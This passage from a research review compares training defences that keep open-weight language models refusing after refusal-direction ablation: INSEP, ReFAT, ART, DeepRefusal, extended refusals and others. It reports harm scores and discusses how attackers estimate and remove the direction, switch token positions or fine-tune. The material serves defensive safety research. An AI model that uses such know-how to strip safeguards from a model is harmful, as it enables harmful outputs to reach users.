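As Labunets's account predicts, models with a lower stable rank refused fewer prompts after their own refusal direction was ablated. But the evidence that latent training made the model more vulnerable than the original is weak, because the gap is only 3.5 points and the confidence intervals overlap. Both models differ from the embedding-trained one by much more than the uncertainty. These rates were all measured after ablation, so part of any gap could come from differences in how often the models refused before it.

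Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions, where harmful and harmless prompts looked less separable after latent training. This model didn't refuse more prompts than the original after ablation, as it should have if lower separability protected refusal. But a two-dimensional plot is weaker evidence of separability than a measured d′.

The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of the prompts after the researchers removed its own refusal direction, but only 13.7% after they removed the direction estimated from the latent-trained model (last column of the table). That is about the same rate as the other models. Its apparent resistance came mostly from a poor estimate of the direction, much as Bashkir prompts gave a useless direction while English prompts gave one that worked.

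## Training that hides or spreads the refusal signal

Most of the evidence so far comes from models as their developers released them. The closest thing to an experiment is to change a model's geometry through training, then measure how much ablation reduces refusal. Brugere and colleagues did this with INSEP, which trains a model to stop separating harmful and harmless prompts along the difference in means while still refusing the harmful ones. Other groups have trained models to refuse with their refusal direction removed, or have rewritten the refusals in the training data. These methods all change more than the geometry, so it matters which part of the training protects the refusals.

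### How INSEP lowers separability

At each training step, INSEP re-estimates the difference-in-means direction from a batch of prompts, as an attacker would after each change to the weights. It then measures how far apart the two classes are along that direction. The measure for each layer, d, is the squared gap between the class means divided by the sum of the variances. In the toy model with a gap of 5 and standard deviations of 1, d is 25/2 = 12.5. Training could lower it to 0.5 by closing the gap to 1 or by widening both standard deviations to 5. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't lower d, because the gap and the spread would shrink together.

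A model could also lower d by losing the ability to recognise harm, and it would then stop refusing. The full loss therefore has three more terms:

L = λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P.

Here d₀ is the separability before training, and each λ is a weight. R is the loss on the original model's own refusals of harmful prompts, and C is the loss on its own answers to harmless ones. P is the loss on the same refusals when the reply has already begun with an agreeable phrase. Brugere and colleagues left out harmful prompts that the original model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so that training wouldn't reinforce that model's mistakes.

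INSEP also chooses its training prompts adversarially, picking from 128 prompts per class the 64 harmful and 64 harmless ones that separate best. With thousands of coordinates, some direction separates any batch perfectly, so INSEP first fixes a single axis and compares prompts only along it. Once each class is sorted along this axis, its best 64 prompts are always consecutive. This leaves 65 candidate sets per class instead of about 10³⁷, and 65² = 4,225 pairs to check.

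### Separability and harm in a small Llama model

Brugere and colleagues measured separability and the effect of ablation in Llama-3.2-1B, before and after INSEP training. They estimated the difference-in-means direction and the whitened direction from the same prompts, then ablated each separately. They measured harm on other prompts using the StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Direction ablated | AUC along it | Harm after ablation |
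|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Original | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

Separability along the difference in means fell to chance, and the attack stopped working. Even after ablation, the INSEP model was less harmful than the unablated original model, which had a harm score of 0.08.

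A classifier using the whitened direction could still tell harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but ablating that direction did no more damage than ablating the difference in means. In the original model, too, the whitened direction separated the prompts better than the difference in means, but ablating it did less damage, as in the two-axis example. Brugere and colleagues found that the whitened direction already separated the prompts at the original model's first layer, before any processing that could lead to a refusal, and concluded that it tracks what the prompts are about.

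The AUC of the best linear classifier, the usual measure of linear separability, was about 1 both before and after training, so it could not have predicted the change in harm. The AUC along the difference in means fell along with harm, but this compares only one model before and after training.

Training reduced the separation mostly by closing the gap between the class means. Over the standard 150 steps, the gap shrank by a factor of about 24, from 2.13 to 0.09, while the standard deviation within the classes grew by a factor of about 3.4, from 0.39 to 1.33. The Mahalanobis distance fell much less, from 18.63 to 4.67, which is still enough for a nearly perfect classifier. After 900 steps, it was 2.68.

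The AUC of 0.488 slightly overstates how well INSEP removes the separation, since other measurements on the INSEP models gave 0.53 to 0.59. When the researchers estimated the direction from a separate set of prompts that INSEP had not trained on, the AUC was 0.65. Yet harm after ablation was only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the original model under the same attack. The attack can therefore fail even when some separation remains along the estimated direction.

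### Why ablation fails on the trained model

Brugere and colleagues attribute their result to a failure of estimation, which is probably part of the explanation. In the original model, directions estimated from separate sets of 300 prompts per class had a cosine similarity of 0.99. After INSEP training, the average similarity fell to about 0.8 and the class means were much closer together.

But a cosine of 0.8 is still high. If two independent estimates have that cosine with each other, each should have a cosine of about √0.8, or 0.9, with the true difference in means. So the attacker can still find that direction fairly accurately, but removing it has little effect.

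By the earlier removal formula, ablating the exact difference in means removes the whole average gap in any refusal score that is linear in the activation. The INSEP model still refused after ablation. Its later layers might respond to the small part of the gap that the estimate missed, respond non-linearly to the activation, or read the information from other token positions. Brugere and colleagues say that refusal must now depend on structure that the ablation can't remove, but they have not identified that structure.

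### How much the separability term contributes

INSEP also trains the model to refuse after an agreeable opening, and that alone might make its refusals harder to remove. To test this, Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B, removing one term of the loss at a time.

| Training | Harm after plain ablation | Harm after affine edit | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.576 | 99.0% |
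| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.053 | 100.0% |
| Without the separability term | 0.381 | 0.037 | 99.6% |
| Without the refusal term | 0.263 | 0.065 | 99.1% |
| Without refusals after agreeable openings | 0.270 | 0.141 | 99.6% |
| Without the term for harmless prompts | 0.030 | 0.035 | 58.7% |

Under plain ablation, the training without a separability term lowered harm from 0.80 to 0.38, and adding that term lowered it to 0.05. Added in this order, the separability term supplied about 44% of the total reduction. That share depends on the order, because leaving out either kind of refusal training also raised harm to over 0.26. The terms seem to work together, so separability has no fixed share of the reduction.

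The separability term made no useful difference against the affine edit, since harm was already 0.037 without it. Plain ablation and the affine edit start from the same estimated direction, so one would expect a defence that spoils the estimate to help against both. But the term did lower harm against the other two weight edits in the study, from 0.39 and 0.44 to 0.08 for both.

The published separability measurements are for the Llama model, so we don't know how separable the classes were in each of these Qwen variants. Training without the term may also have lowered separability somewhat, because INSEP still chose the most separable prompts. When the researchers also chose the prompts at random, harm after plain ablation rose from 0.38 to 0.43.

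A variant of INSEP provides a rough test of whether more separability leaves a model more exposed. It stops editing a layer once the separability there is close to what random labels would produce, and a threshold sets how close. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3, which leaves more separability in place, lowered the combined score for safety and quality from 0.82 to 0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.60 to 0.51 in a Mistral model. We'd expect this if separability matters, but each score averages only two training runs and doesn't measure harm separately.

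### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

An alternative is to leave the signal readable and teach the model to refuse even when someone removes it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method of this kind, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had found that four types of jailbreak moved activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset each prompt's component along that direction to its usual value for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Ablating the direction during training therefore seemed a way to simulate many attacks with little compute.

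ReFAT fine-tunes the model on refusals and, with probability p, removes the refusal direction from the activations first:

L = −p · E[log π(y | x, H − R)] − (1 − p) · E[log π(y | x, H)] + (loss on harmless prompts).

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, H is the model's activations and R is the refusal component at each layer. ReFAT recalculates R every few steps as the model changes.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma-7B. Training on the same refusals without removing the direction left the rates at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, so the simulated ablation accounted for much of the benefit. After ablation, the trained Llama model sometimes opened with a playful remark, as the ordinary model did, but then refused, so its refusals depended less on the opening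 words.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposed ART, which edits the weights instead of the activations during training. At each step, ART makes an ablated copy of the model, calculates how to make harmful answers less likely in that copy, and applies the same change to the original. A second loss term keeps the original refusing.

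ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and from 99% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. These rates look high partly because Kuo and colleagues counted an attack on a prompt as successful if any of many different edits worked. But ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from 0%.

Kuo and colleagues also plotted activations from an ablated Llama-3.2-1B as it wrote its replies. In this small sample, the model refused every harmful prompt whose activation stayed distinct from those of harmless prompts. When the activations of harmful prompts had moved towards the harmless ones, it answered some of the prompts and refused several others. The plot shows only two dimensions, so the overlapping activations may have differed in others.

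The strongest reported results come from DeepRefusal, described by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. It estimates one direction from the original model and keeps it fixed. During training, it removes that direction at random layers and token positions:

h′ = h − q·m·r̂(r̂ᵀh),

where q is 0 or 1 for each layer and m is 0 or 1 for each token position within it. At the usual setting, each is 1 half the time, so the model loses the direction at about a quarter of all layer and token combinations. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after its answer has already begun harmfully.

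The next table gives the success rate of ablation in each trained model, first with a direction estimated from that model and then with the direction from the original model.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 90.4% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5% / 70.8% | 73.3% / 20.7% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Representation rerouting | 1.2% / 48.0% | 66.0% / 7.9% | 39.5% / 27.8% |
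| DeepRefusal | 0.2% / 0.4% | 36.9% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.3% |

DeepRefusal almost completely stopped the attack in two models. In a third, Llama-2-7B, the original direction no longer worked at all, but a newly estimated one still succeeded on 36.9% of prompts. This fits Brugere and colleagues' criticism that this family of methods protects a model only against the direction used in training. The results for the other two models don't fit it, because newly estimated directions failed there too.

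In Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal also resisted attacks using directions that Xie and colleagues constructed in other ways, including one perpendicular to the boundary of a trained linear classifier. In the undefended model, attacks using the classifier direction succeeded on 66.9% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for the difference in means. As in the INSEP experiment, attacking the direction chosen to separate the classes was less effective.

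The results depend heavily on how often training removes the direction. In one set of runs on Llama-3-8B, ablation succeeded on 73.5% of prompts when q and m were each 1 with probability 0.3, but on only 3.3% when the probability was 0.5. The model refused 23.5% of harmless prompts at probability 0.3, 28.5% at 0.5, and 49.5% when training always removed the direction.

None of these three methods has a term that pushes the classes together. Brugere and colleagues describe the classes as still separable after such training, but they measured separability only in INSEP models. If they are right, DeepRefusal shows that refusal can survive ablation without loss of separability, at least in some models.

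### Conflicting results for ReFAT

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models. The table shows harm after plain ablation for four of the seven.

| Model | Undefended | ReFAT | ART | Representation rerouting | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
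| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

INSEP lowered harm in all eight models. ReFAT, which had done well in its own paper, raised harm in five of them. ReFAT also scored worse than no defence on combined safety and quality in five models, though not exactly the same five.

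The two papers tested different implementations of ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues had no public code for it, so they rebuilt it from the published description, using different training data and mostly different models. Both papers tested a Mistral-7B model, but they used different versions of it, different questions and different ways of judging harm.

The rebuilt version of ReFAT seems to have weakened refusal in general. When an attacker forced Qwen2.5-7B to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, an attack that doesn't use the refusal direction, the harm score was 0.10 for the undefended model and 0.53 with ReFAT. This suggests a problem with the refusals or other data used in training rather than with the idea of simulating ablation. Poor settings are a less likely cause, because the researchers tried 100 configurations of ReFAT on the same model and the best three still had harm scores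 of 0.60 to 0.67 after plain ablation.

Xie and colleagues tested a version of DeepRefusal that recalculated the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, and ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of prompts in Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT on a model of the same name. According to Xie and colleagues, the recalculated direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal, so training may have been removing the wrong direction. Their version was also not an exact copy of ReFAT.

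ReFAT can probably work, because the original paper found consistent results on three models, but its success seems to depend on details that the description doesn't specify. INSEP's designers ran their own method but had to rebuild both ReFAT and ART, so the comparison between ReFAT and INSEP is weak evidence that lowering separability is better than training through ablation.

### Longer refusals

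Changing the whole refusal, not only its opening, might also make a single direction less important. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues tested this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) with "extended refusals", which give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why the request is unethical. They had GPT-4o write these refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts and mixed them with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers.

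They fine-tuned three chat models on this data and ablated a refusal direction estimated from each. They also measured the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations before and after ablation.

| Model | Refusals | Distance before | Distance after | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 112.0 | 83.3 | 20.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Extended | 74.6 | 61.0 | 92.7% |
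| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 100.9 | 67.0 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Extended | 79.6 | 71.9 | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 76.3 | 47.5 | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Extended | 75.0 | 65.0 | 96.7% |

Before ablation, the distance between the classes was almost the same in the ordinary and extended versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ablation then cut the ordinary version's refusal rate by about 80 percentage points and the extended version's by about 3. The distance did not predict this difference, though it does not measure the spread within each class.

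Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the extended models keep refusing because their classes stay further apart after ablation. That fits the two Qwen models but not Llama-2, whose ordinary version had the larger distance after ablation (83.3 compared with 61.0) but refused far less. The extended version of Llama-2 did lose a smaller share of its original distance (18% compared with 26%), but this difference seems too small to explain a 72-point gap in refusal.

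The method of counting refusals may also favour the extended models. A language model judged whether each reply was safe, and safe replies counted as refusals. If ablation removed the refusal sentence but left the neutral overview and the ethical explanation, the reply could still count as a refusal.

Ablation damaged the extended models more than the ordinary ones. The extended Llama-2 fell from 100% to 89.1% coherent replies and lost 4.6 points on MMLU, while the ordinary one stayed fully coherent and lost 0.7 points. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this to mean that refusal has become entangled with the model's general abilities. This may help developers, because an attacker would be left with a worse model.

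### More neurons or more directions

A refusal signal can also be spread over more neurons. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, developed distributed safety alignment mainly as a defence against attackers who switch off individual neurons. The method first estimates how much each neuron contributes to refusal:

S = average of max(0, −a · ∂L/∂a),

where a is the neuron's activation and L is the loss on a refusal. To a first approximation, −a · ∂L/∂a is how much the loss would rise if the neuron were switched off. Training then keeps the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons off, along with a random 15% of the rest, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. All the neurons are back on when training ends.

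Under the most severe pruning attack in the paper, the training reduced harmful answers to 313 prompts from 279 to 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 210 to 37 in Llama-3.2-1B. The trained models kept their scores on general tests.

Spreading refusal over neurons doesn't necessarily spread it over directions. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.05 to an activation's component along r̂ when a prompt is harmful, and the model refuses if the total is above 3. Switching off any 30 neurons lowers the total from 5 to 3.5, so the model still refuses, but ablating r̂ lowers it to zero. Protection against pruning is therefore only indirect evidence of protection against ablation. Xie, Shi and colleagues used ablation only as an additional test.

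### Low harm from damaged models

Some defences lower harm scores by damaging the model. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, trains a model to divert its activations from those that would lead to harmful content. In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, it reduced the harm score after ablation to 0.01 in Mistral-7B, but only 62% of the model's replies were coherent. In both Qwen models, it preserved the quality of the replies but had almost no effect on harm.

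*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) hides the signal more directly. It replaces refusal-related activations with random substitutes and adjusts the later layers to detect them. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered harm after ablation to 0.04, slightly below INSEP, but only 54% of replies were coherent. The Gemma model mentioned earlier that rarely answered questions directly had the same defence.

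Damage of this kind makes it harder to use these models as evidence about separability. If a model produces fragments whatever the prompt, we can't tell from its low harm score where its refusal signal was. INSEP mostly avoided this problem, and at least 95% of each model's replies were coherent. Its largest side effect was in Phi-4, where refusals of harmless requests rose from about 10% to 22%.

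ART's results are mixed in the same way. In Llama-3.2-1B it had the lowest harm of the defences in the table, but many of its replies were the evasive non-answers described earlier. In Mistral-7B it did better than INSEP under plain ablation (0.24 compared with 0.32), and 98% of its replies were coherent. A defence can therefore work without low separability along the difference in means, and low separability wasn't the best defence in every model.

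### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can study a released model for as long as they like, so a defence's results against a fixed set of attacks are an upper limit on how well it works.

INSEP trains on activations at one token position, but an attacker can estimate a direction at others. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose among five positions in Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm score was 0.33 for INSEP and 0.80 for the undefended model. Extending INSEP to all five positions lowered its score to 0.13 but took 500 training steps instead of 150. Part of INSEP's protection therefore came from hiding the signal at the position where the attacker was expected to estimate the direction.

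The attacker could also use a direction from another model. In Llama-3-8B defended with representation rerouting, a direction estimated from the defended model succeeded on only 1.2% of prompts, while the undefended model's direction succeeded on 48.0%. Abbas and colleagues found something similar after embedding adversarial training. Testing the undefended model's direction would be particularly informative for INSEP, because the method makes the defended model's own difference in means a poor guide for the attacker. If that direction still removed refusal, INSEP would have hidden it without making the model less dependent on it.

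Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model for its effect on refusal. Such an attacker doesn't need harmful and harmless activations to be separable along the difference in means or any other direction chosen in advance. Other attacks remove several directions at once or reshape the whole distribution of harmful activations to match the harmless one, so closing the gap between the means may not stop them.

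Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. Fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. Conversely, Kuo and colleagues found that ablation still raised harmful answers from 2% to 73% in a model defended with SEAM, which was designed against fine-tuning. They argue that robust protection would require removing the harmful knowledge, because a model that still has it can be made to produce it in some other way.
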